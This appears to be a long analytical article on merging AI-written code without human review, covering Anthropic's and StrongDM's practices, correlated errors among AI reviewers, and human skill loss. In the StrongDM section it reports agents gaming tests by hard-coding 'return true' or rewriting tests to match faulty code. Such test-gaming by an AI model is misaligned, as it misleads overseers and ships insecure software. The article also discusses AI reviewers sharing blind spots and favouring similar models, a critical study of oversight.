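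A developer can also type a single command, after which Claude opens the pull request, reviews it, fixes the findings it considers valid and watches the change for up to seven days. The command does not include edits to the files that set rules for agents and automated tests. A person has to commit those edits separately, which makes it harder for an agent to loosen its own rules during an ordinary change.

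### Who owns a change, and who knows the code

Under the team's rule, "You land it, you own it", the person who lands (merges) a change is responsible for it, even if Claude wrote and reviewed every line. The rule at least makes it clear who is accountable for a fault, and that person can't shift the blame to the agent or to the colleague who clicked "approve".

The ownership rule is harder to apply when an agent merges the code. Wu told Willison in July that Claude Tag, a version of Claude that works in a team's chat channels, landed 65% of the product engineering team's pull requests. A team can tell Claude Tag to watch a channel for bug reports, propose a fix for each one and alert the engineer who last edited that part of the code. Because nobody asked for the particular fix, its owner could be the engineer who receives the alert, the person who set up the instruction weeks earlier or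 whoever approves the merge, if anyone does. A company that adopts the rule needs to decide in advance who the owner is. Whether it could then fairly blame that person is a separate question.

The goal of one human per change also removes much of the accountability that a pull request used to provide. If the author is the only human involved, nobody else asks for an explanation before the merge. Agents can still block the change, but the author is not accountable to them.

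InfoQ reports the team's claim that no one person understands, or needs to understand, how all of Claude Code works. The first part of the claim is uncontroversial. Shihipar told Willison that "no one knows every branching part of the codebase", and the same was true of most large programs long before AI. An engineer at a bank might know the mortgage system and almost nothing about the cash machines.

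But the bank probably has somebody else who knows the cash machines. A company can manage without anyone who understands the whole as long as someone understands each part, or can learn it in time. Letting changes merge without a human reader puts that understanding at risk, especially in the outer parts of the product, where the team has cut human review the most. Wang accepts that review should also spread understanding, but deals mainly with finding faults. The team measures approvals, waiting times and reverts, which would not show if its engineers understood less of the product than a year before.

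### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, has gone further than Anthropic. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes a three-person team that McCarthy, a StrongDM co-founder, started with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan in July 2025. Under the team's rules, people may neither write code nor review it. People write specifications and describe what users should be able to do. Agents write the code, run it and revise it until the results are good enough.

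The team soon found that agents took shortcuts to pass its tests. For example, suppose a function controls whether an employee may open a file, and a test checks that it returns "true" for someone who has permission. An agent can pass the test by writing a function that consists only of the line "return true", which lets everybody in the company open the file. An agent that can edit the tests can also rewrite the test to match the faulty code.

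StrongDM's answer was to use scenarios, which are stories about a user that cover a whole task, such as a new employee joining a company and gaining access to the right documents. The team often keeps scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agents cannot see them. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well. Hiding the scenarios probably becomes somewhat less effective over time. If agents learn that a hidden scenario has failed and revise the code until it passes, they will gradually fit the code to that scenario without ever reading it.

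Much of StrongDM's software contains AI itself and may behave differently each time it runs, so a simple pass or fail result is of little use to the team. The team instead uses a satisfaction score, which is the fraction of all observed runs through all the scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model often makes that judgement. If agents run 200 scenarios ten times each and the model judges 1,940 of the 2,000 runs satisfactory, the score is 97%.

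Very different products could have the same 97% pass rate. The 60 failed runs might come from 60 scenarios that each failed once, which suggests occasional unreliability, or from six scenarios that failed every time. If one of those six checks that a dismissed employee loses access to the company's files, the product is unfit for sale despite its pass rate. A team would need to examine each failure and set some requirements that the product must meet regardless of its average.

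The software also has to work with other companies' services, so the team had agents build replicas of Okta (which manages logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Willison says the agents worked from each service's public documentation, and Taylor tested the replicas with the popular programs for connecting to these services. StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the replicas without paying for each request or reaching a usage limit, and it can test failures that would be dangerous to cause on the real services.

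A replica of the bank would have been the best defence against the double charge, if it could accept a payment and lose the reply. But agents can copy only the behaviour they know about. If the bank's documentation never mentions that replies sometimes go missing, the replica may always reply, and then even running thousands of scenarios an hour won't reveal the fault.

When Willison visited in October 2025, the team had working demonstrations of its coding agent, the replicas and many simulated users. This was impressive for three people after three months, especially before much stronger coding models came out in November. But McCarthy gives no figures for faults, security incidents or reverts, so his account shows that a team can build software this way, but not how reliable or secure that software is. Willison was struck that the team had chosen a product that manages permissions, because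 security software was the last thing he expected anyone to build from code that no one had read.

He also questioned the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team that spends less than $1,000 per engineer on AI in a day has room to improve, and Willison puts this at $20,000 per engineer a month. Existing software is another obstacle. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, observes that most teams do not start from scratch, and compares them to self-driving cars that have to share the road with human drivers. A team with a ten-year-old payment system has code whose purpose nobody wrote down, and its specifications and scenarios will have gaps. However, it can use the old system to test the new one. Osmani recommends running both on the same inputs and investigating every difference, which works well when the new version is supposed to behave like the old.

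### What a lower revert rate can and cannot show

Between June and September 2026, the number of merges into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is the best evidence in favour of the process, because the share should have risen if removing human reviewers had let through many obvious faults.

The number of reverts can rise even as the share of changes reverted falls. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in one month and reverts 5% of them, or 50. Later it merges 2,000 in a month and reverts 3%, or 60. The share has fallen by 40%, but there are 10 more reverts. When merges double, the number of reverts falls only if the share falls by more than half. An engineering manager may care mainly about the share, since each change presumably does some good, but a customer notices how often the product breaks.

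A change in the mix of work could produce the same numbers without any improvement in the code or the review. Suppose half of the first 1,000 changes are routine, with 1% reverted, and half are difficult, with 9% reverted. The team reverts 5 routine changes and 45 difficult ones, or 50 in all. Agents then add 1,000 more routine changes, such as corrected error messages and extra tests, while the difficult work stays the same. The team now reverts 15 of the 1,500 routine changes and 45 of the 500 difficult ones. The total is 60 out of 2,000, the same 3% as in the earlier example, although neither kind of change has become safer. Agents that split one task into several small pull requests would have a similar effect. A team can check for this by comparing changes of similar size and risk.

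Reverts also depend on somebody noticing the fault. If 10% of changes are faulty and the team finds and reverts half of them, the revert rate is 5%. If it later reverts only three in ten, the rate drops to 3% even though 10% of changes are still faulty. Nothing in the published figures suggests that this happened at Anthropic, whose employees use Claude Code all day and would notice many problems. But a team that stops reading its code loses one way of noticing faults, so the revert rate becomes less reliable just as the team starts to depend on it more.

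Even when engineers find a fault, they may not revert the change. The Claude Code team can instead turn off a flag or "fix forward", which means merging a repair on top of the faulty code. As agents make repairs faster, fixing forward becomes more attractive, so the share of changes reverted can fall even if faults are just as common.

Slow harms may never show up. An attacker might find a security hole a year after the merge, when other code depends on the faulty part and nobody can simply remove it. Code that works but is needlessly complicated makes every later change a little harder, and no single merge is to blame. Anthropic published its figures on 15 October, so the last of the September changes had had only about two weeks to cause problems. The team tracks incidents as well as reverts, which should catch some faults it fixed without a revert, but incidents, like reverts, begin only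 when somebody notices a problem.

Newer models may also have contributed to the improvement. Anthropic released several between June and September, including Fable 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. These probably wrote better code, and the reviewers ran on better models too. The results are encouraging for the combination of models, tests, reviewers and staged releases, but they do not show how much the team lost or gained by asking fewer people to read the code. To find out, the team would have to change only the number of people reading the code and keep everything else the same.

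### Merging without a human reviewer elsewhere

Outside Anthropic, merging an agent's work without a human reviewer is already common. Amplifying's *Autonomy*, an index of coding agents' activity on the code-hosting site GitHub, examined 230 merged pull requests by agents from 7 May to 5 June 2026 and found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The pull requests came from repositories that Amplifying calls significant, meaning they belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark.

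People reviewed 87.5% of the changes by Cursor and 78.3% of those by GitHub Copilot, but only 38.7% of those by OpenAI's Codex and a third of those by Claude Code. When Amplifying included less significant repositories, the figure for Claude Code fell to 24.2%. These differences may reflect who uses each agent more than how much they trust it, since a developer working alone has no colleague to ask for a review.

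The sample is small, and Amplifying labels the index a preview whose numbers may change. The index can publish a rate for an agent from as few as ten changes. It includes only changes to public code, which excludes most commercial software, and only those that an agent visibly signed. The public record also doesn't reliably show whether anyone read the code. An author may study every line of an agent's change and merge it without a recorded review, or a reviewer may approve a change after a glance. Maintainers of small projects also merged plenty of their own work unreviewed before agents existed, so the 44.3% figure reveals little about the effect of AI without a comparable figure for human-written changes.

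Most of the evidence on companies' private code comes from the companies themselves. ZURB, a design company, reports that at Intercom, which makes customer-service software, pull requests approved by AI ship five times faster than those approved by humans and are reverted less often. The speed is easy to believe, since an AI agent doesn't take breaks. The difference in revert rates is much harder to interpret. ZURB advises letting a risk score decide who reviews each change. If Intercom does this, its human reviewers receive the riskier changes, which would be reverted more often even if the humans reviewed far better than the AI.

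A fairer comparison would randomly assign changes with the same risk score to human or AI reviewers. The company would then need to follow both groups of changes for months and count repairs and incidents as well as reverts. It could also give engineers enough time to read a sample of the AI-approved changes closely and look for problems the automated reviewers missed.

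## Whether AI checkers miss the same errors

The Claude Code team has several AI reviewers check each change, and all of them are Claude. The extra reviewers add less protection the more often they miss the same faults. Researchers call mistakes that tend to occur on the same cases correlated errors.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fault with probability p. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss a given fault is

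p² + r·p(1−p)

If two reviewers each miss a fraction p of faults, and their misses have correlation r, both miss p² + rp(1 − p) of the faults. The p² term is the share they would both miss by coincidence, and the rest comes from overlap in what they miss. With p = 0.1, the first reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 faults. The second catches 90 of those if r = 0, leaving 1% of all faults missed, but only 45 if r = 0.5, leaving 5.5% missed. A single reviewer that missed 5% would do slightly better than the pair at r = 0.5.

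Reviewers with nothing in common can still miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to see than others. In an extreme case, every reviewer finds the same nine faults in ten and misses the tenth. Each reviewer's miss rate is then 10%, r is 1, and adding more reviewers would find nothing new. A fault that depends on an undocumented quirk of a bank's systems may be one that every reviewer misses.

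For a larger panel, statisticians use the effective number of voters, n/(1+(n−1)r), where n is the number of voters and r is the correlation between any two votes. This is the number of independent votes whose average would be as noisy as the average of the n correlated votes. At r = 0.5, five voters are equivalent to about 1.7 independent voters, and a hundred are equivalent to fewer than two.

Both formulas assume that the reviewers err equally often, and the formula for panels also assumes that every pair is equally correlated. The effective number measures how noisy an average is, not how often a majority is right. It is also a poor guide when any one reviewer can block a change, because a fault then gets through only if every reviewer misses it. With three or more reviewers, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often that happens.

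### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of independence used human programmers. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The method would be very reliable if the versions failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

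Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran every program on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

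Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also shared failures. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically equivalent but not at a computer's limited precision.

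About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. They suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If that also holds for AI review, another reviewer is most likely to miss the same faults that the tests and the first reviewer missed.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and some of his former students criticized the programming problem in the experiment as small, the testing as inadequate and the development process as casual. They said that their own stricter method had produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults does not test independence, since two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They add that a NASA-led experiment reached the same conclusion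 as theirs, using 20 programs developed by a method close to their critics'.

Knight and Leveson make the stronger case about independence, but voting still helped in their experiment. The average program failed on 700 tests in a million and the average group of three on about 40, so voting reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on roughly one test in a million, an improvement of several hundred times.

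Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two of those 48 programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, when only 115 such tests were expected. Many made the same geometry mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the agent often made no difference.

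Majority voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two sound programs can easily outvote it. Of the groups that still failed, the worst failed 419 tests and the average was about 416, so nearly all of them probably contained the same mistake, which many programs shared and voting did little to correct.

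### How alike language models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

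The 60% measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not measure how often they err on the same question, so it is not the r in the formulas above. A reviewer that misses a fault in a program can be wrong in only one way, by reporting nothing, so two reviewers that miss the same fault always give the same wrong answer.

A measure from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, comes closer to r. Two reviewers that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of cases even if their errors are unrelated. The measure therefore takes the agreement beyond that level as a fraction of the most there could be:

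(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two reviewers agree on 91% of cases, the result is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, which equals r in this simple case. The full version also uses the models' stated probabilities and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, including models from different developers. They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If code review works the same way, an AI reviewer may be too lenient with code from a model that reasons similarly. The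 researchers caution that the correlation they measured does not show that similarity causes the leniency.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on less than one item. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two similar sets of questions, the best member scored higher than the panel.

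Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. Ten judgements by small open models provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time. However, the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Their three judgements provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones.

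Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong on a question, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong, so those judges appear to share a mistake. This matters most for judges that make few real mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that altering up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation they measured for the ten weaker judgements. But for models that get only 8% of the questions wrong, a few bad labels could explain much of the overlap.

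The correlation between frontier and open models was only 0.07, so a mixed panel of eleven had a much higher effective number of voters than the three leading models. The mixed panel was less accurate on one dataset, 91.5% against 93.3%, because it included judges that were often wrong, but it did better on the other. A company choosing a second reviewer has to consider how accurate it is as well as how much it differs from the first.

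### What a second model finds in code

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) is the closest test of whether AI reviewers miss the same errors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two separate reviews by Claude found 64.

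The gain may come as much from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material as from its being a different model. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. The mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. If the two models' misses were unrelated, the pair would have missed about 54, so r is roughly 0.3. The automatic scoring may have undercounted Claude's findings, because it looked for Korean keywords and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

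*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) shows how much it can matter which model reviews the other's code. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs written by Codex with GPT-5.5, its revisions fixed 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, its revisions fixed 3 and broke 13. Claude's revisions of its own programs fixed 3 and broke 3. The direct comparison between the two mixed pairings was not statistically significant, but a team whose better model writes the code should not assume that a weaker reviewer will improve it.

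*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that three models given the same tasks kept writing the same kinds of security hole. But self-review can still help, because a model can recognise a fault in code it wrote earlier. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked models to review the security of 89 provably vulnerable pieces of code that the models had written, and they identified 70 of the 89. Because every piece was vulnerable, the test could not show how often a model would also wrongly flag safe code.

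In October 2026, paddo published logs from real work in which Codex, Grok or Gemini reviewed changes that Claude had already reviewed. Of these 51 reviews, 45 found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and 29 found a serious one. Codex and Grok independently found one bug that counted a refund twice after the payment company's reply timed out. The bug closely resembles the online shop's double charge, which suggests that a different model might have caught that fault before release.

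The figure of 29 out of 51 is weaker evidence than it looks, as paddo explains. Claude was reviewing at medium effort, some code changed between the two reviews, and 12 of the 29 came from a single pull request. A small model extracted the counts, and paddo only spot-checked them. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes. The analysis also didn't include a second review by Claude for comparison, which might have found some of the same bugs. Even so, several of the bugs were dangerous, including one that would have let a user read another user's files.

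Models from different companies can miss the same bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested four models from three families on bugs that a reviewer could recognise only with knowledge of the business. The models were not given the specification, and detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. In an earlier test, which used only Claude, a function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five reviews, Claude criticised how the data was sorted but said the calculation was correct. Telling the reviewer which method the business uses would probably help more in that case than adding another reviewer.

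### When more checkers make a system less safe

After the September 2001 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) argues that extra guards can reduce security through three mechanisms. All three have counterparts in software.

A single cause can defeat several safeguards at once, and a new safeguard can bring its own danger. An extra guard, for example, might help a thief. Likewise, every AI reviewer with access to a company's private code gives attackers another system to break into, and reviewers built on the same model may all be misled by the same comment in the code.

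Another problem is shirking. Guards may be less watchful if they expect a colleague to raise the alarm, and engineers may skim a change because an AI agent has already approved it.

Sagan also warns that organisations take greater risks when they feel better protected. Suppose the online shop's developers write 1,000 faulty changes a year and its one reviewer misses 10% of them, so 100 reach customers. A second reviewer with r = 0.5 reduces that to 55. If the shop then feels safe enough to double its output, 110 faulty changes reach customers, 10 more than before it added the second reviewer. The shop may still be better off, because it also gets twice as many useful changes.

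Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that planners should not treat guards as independent components, and extends the point to any safety-critical job where someone decides how many people to assign. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, used a simple simulation of a guarded site and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Extra checks can still improve reliability. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs were much more reliable than single programs. But a company should watch what else changes when it adds a reviewer.

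### What independence costs in false alarms

A company can make its checkers less alike by using a mix of models from different developers, tests that run the code, and human reviewers. This produces more false alarms, because checkers that catch different faults also tend to flag different things by mistake.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty. Suppose also that two reviewers each miss 10% of the faulty changes and wrongly object to 5% of the sound ones, and that their errors are unrelated.

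| Who can block a change | Faulty changes caught, out of 50 | Sound changes blocked, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer working alone | 45 | about 48 |
| Either of two reviewers | 49 or 50 | about 93 |
| Two reviewers, only if both object | 40 or 41 | 2 or 3 |

Letting either of two reviewers block a change catches four or five more faults than a single reviewer would, but also blocks about 45 more correct changes. That is worthwhile for payment code but probably not for the wording of a help page. Requiring both reviewers to object nearly eliminates false alarms, but lets through about twice as many faults as a single reviewer would.

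Another approach is to let either reviewer object and then check each objection. In paddo's logs, about one in four of the second models' findings were wrong, and Claude threw those out. Having Claude check the findings saves a lot of time, but it also lets Claude overrule the reviewer that was supposed to catch what it misses. If Claude fails to recognize that a finding is right, it may discard a real bug, and the log will record that bug as a false alarm.

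A test can settle many of these disputes better than another opinion. If a reviewer suspects a double charge, they can simulate a bank whose reply gets lost and check whether the customer is charged twice. The hard part is thinking of the test. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, a commentary on StrongDM's software factory, argues that testing works because a human tester makes different assumptions from the programmer. It argues that this difference shrinks when the same model does both jobs.

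People's errors are not independent either, as Knight and Leveson's students showed, but they may overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli also calculated effective votes for human annotators and got 4.0 to 5.8, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models, though the answer key was a majority vote of people. An engineer may also know something that no document records, such as how the bank behaved during its last breakdown.

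A company can measure how often its reviewers miss the same faults by planting some. If two reviewers each miss 10% of 500 planted faults, both would miss about 5 of the same faults if their misses were unrelated, but 27 or 28 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. That difference is easy to see, but the test covers only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant, and it works only while misses are fairly common. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need, because joint failures would be too rare to observe in any practical amount of testing.

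## What happens to human understanding and attention

Engineers rely mostly on building and repairing software to learn things that no document records, such as how a bank's systems behave during a breakdown. AI agents now do much of the building and repairing.

### Naur's theory of a program

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programmers chiefly produce their own understanding of a program, which he called a theory, and that the code and documents are secondary. A programmer who has this theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the real activity it serves, justify why the part is the way it is, and work out how best to meet a new demand. Naur thought this last ability depends on noticing how the new demand resembles something the program already does. He believed that written rules cannot capture that kind of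 recognition, so documentation cannot pass on the whole theory.

One of Naur's examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. One group wrote it and a second group set out to extend it. The second group had the code, full documentation and advice from the first, yet several of their proposals ignored features the compiler already had and added patches that would have spoiled its design. The first group saw this at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had taken over without such guidance, Naur found that the original structure was still visible but that additions had made it ineffective.

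Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and giving correct results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. When an agent writes the program, such a team may never have existed. The developer who asked for the payment retry knows why the shop wanted it, which is part of the theory, but may not know that a second attempt is safe only if it carries the same ID as the first.

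The agent can supply some of what is missing, since it can explain code and often changes it well. It has more trouble with knowledge that nobody wrote down. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study of people who build software engineering agents, quotes a practitioner who has to ask colleagues why they wrote something a certain way, "but the model has no way to ask".

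### Comprehension debt

Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners at 12 organisations between February and May 2026 and then surveyed 80 more. They use the term comprehension debt for working software that a team accepts before anyone can explain it or change it safely, putting off understanding it until later. Teams usually know they are doing this. One interviewee said, "I know there is a landmine in the AI-generated code", but felt he had to keep going.

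The debt often starts with a vague request. An agent turns it into a large amount of plausible code, choosing one interpretation before the developer has decided what they want. The developer then has too much code to read. One interviewee said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines and are now 10,000 or 20,000, and that people have started to give up. Because the code works, the team builds on it, and their lack of understanding becomes a problem only when somebody has to restructure or repair it.

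By then the code may also be harder to understand. Interviewees complained that agents add conditions to long blocks of code instead of reorganising them, and one found a function that nothing used and the same thousand lines in two places. Naur saw something very similar happen to the compiler, although people made those additions.

Some comprehension debt is harmless. If the shop builds a page for a weekend sale and deletes it on Monday, nobody needs to understand its code. Somebody does need to understand the payment code, because the shop will keep it for years and may have to change it in a hurry. The debt metaphor also fails in one respect, because a manager can't look up the amount as a borrower can. No accounting system records how much of a company's software its staff could not explain.

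Many teams give the maintenance back to AI, asking an agent to find and fix each bug and then running the old tests to see whether anything else has broken. Of the survey respondents, 53.9% rated this effective. A higher share, 67.1%, rated it effective to keep the specifications and tests and have an agent rewrite the software from scratch when needed. By comparison, 80.8% approved of enforcing an agent's most important limits outside its prompt.

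Naur also preferred writing a new program to reviving a dead one, but he expected the new team to build a theory of the program as they worked. If an agent rewrites the payment system, the staff know no more about it than before.

Interviews cannot show how common comprehension debt is or how much harm it does. Most of the interviewees worked for large technology companies, and all of them built agents for a living. One might expect people in that job to be optimistic, so their complaints deserve some weight.

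### Learning a skill with AI help

Repaying the debt requires people who can read unfamiliar code and find what is wrong with it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether programmers still acquire that ability when an AI system helps them. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could produce complete solutions on request, and the other half worked without AI.

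Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks: writing a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and retrieving records while handling missing ones. Participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and debugging (finding and explaining faults). In an early trial, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

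Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, but everyone in it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap in scores was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI ran into more errors and learned by fixing them.

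The average hides large differences in how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the users into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
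| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Asked it repeatedly to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. So AI help doesn't have to prevent learning, and asking for an explanation after receiving the code may be enough to preserve much of it. But the researchers assigned only whether people used AI, and those with AI chose how to use it. The people who asked good questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. The best result also comes from only two people.

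The experiment also covers about an hour's work with a chat assistant that is now old, so it cannot show how a year of using modern agents affects a professional. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because a developer who delegates to an agent spends less time working out what to ask. That is plausible, although a developer freed from routine coding might spend the time on design.

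### The ironies of automation

Process industries faced a version of this problem decades earlier. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered plants and aircraft in which a computer does the routine work and a human operator watches. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, yet they leave the operator to do whatever they could not work out how to automate and to step in when the automation fails. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases, with less practice at handling them than before.

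Operators who only watch a process for years lose skill, and may handle it clumsily when they have to take over, which is when it most needs skilled control. Their knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people remember what they use and improve it by seeing the results of their own decisions. They also lack up-to-date knowledge of what the process is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for its current behavior. Operators who have to take over from a computer in an emergency don't have that time to prepare.

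The shop's on-call engineer is in much the same position on the Saturday of the double charges. If agents have written and repaired the payment code for a year, she has to learn how it works while customers are losing money. She may be able to stop the damage by reverting the change, even if she doesn't understand the code. Pilots and plant operators often don't have that option. But she still has to find out who paid twice, and whether retrying a refund could duplicate it, as happened with the charges.

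Bainbridge also pointed out that the first automated plants relied on operators who had learned their skills by doing the work by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Software companies now depend on senior engineers who spent years writing and debugging code themselves, and some of them are already losing touch with it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

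She recommended regular practice, on the real process or on a simulator, and warned that the most successful automation, which needs a person least often, may require the most spending on training. A simulator cannot prepare people for faults nobody has foreseen. A software company that followed her advice would pay engineers to repair code by hand when an agent could do it faster, and would count that cost against the savings from automation.

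### Automation bias and complacency

Operators who keep their skills may still not notice when they need them. Psychologists distinguish two related problems. Complacency is monitoring a machine less closely than the situation requires. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. This bias can lead someone to miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, as when a reviewer approves the retry because the AI reviewer found nothing. It can also lead someone to follow a wrong recommendation although other information contradicts it, as when an engineer deletes good code because an agent called it faulty.

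*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of the experiments, found that complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks competing for their attention. In one experiment, people flew a simulator while a computer watched the engine readings. They noticed far fewer of the computer's failures if it had been consistently reliable than if its reliability had varied. Both conditions are present when people review the work of modern coding agents, because the agents are usually right and the reviewers are usually busy.

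The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. In a simulated aviation task, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about the bias reduced how often they followed bad advice, but did not help them notice problems that the machine had failed to report. Pairs did no better than people working alone. A legal duty to keep a human overseer therefore achieves little if the overseer has many other tasks.

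Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Losing a human reviewer is therefore more serious, because a developer who expects a colleague's questions has a reason to check the agent's work before opening the pull request.

Most of this research used simulated cockpits and control rooms. Greiler, in *From Peer Review to Self-Review*, cautions against applying it directly to software, where a reviewer can stop, run a test or come back the next day. It also makes sense to check a reliable machine less than an unreliable one. Reduced checking is a fault only if people check less than the machine's record and the possible harm justify, which is hard for an outsider to establish.

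### How people review AI-written changes

The best-known study of reviewers' behaviour, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), has this difficulty. It followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by coding agents in public projects between January and July 2025, and divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Across all 11,429 reviews, the share that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half to 36.8% in the later half. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict rather than rejections. Between reviewers' first tenth of reviews and their last, the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

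Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning people inspect less after many uneventful reviews. They have some good evidence against other explanations. The typical size of the changes stayed the same. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

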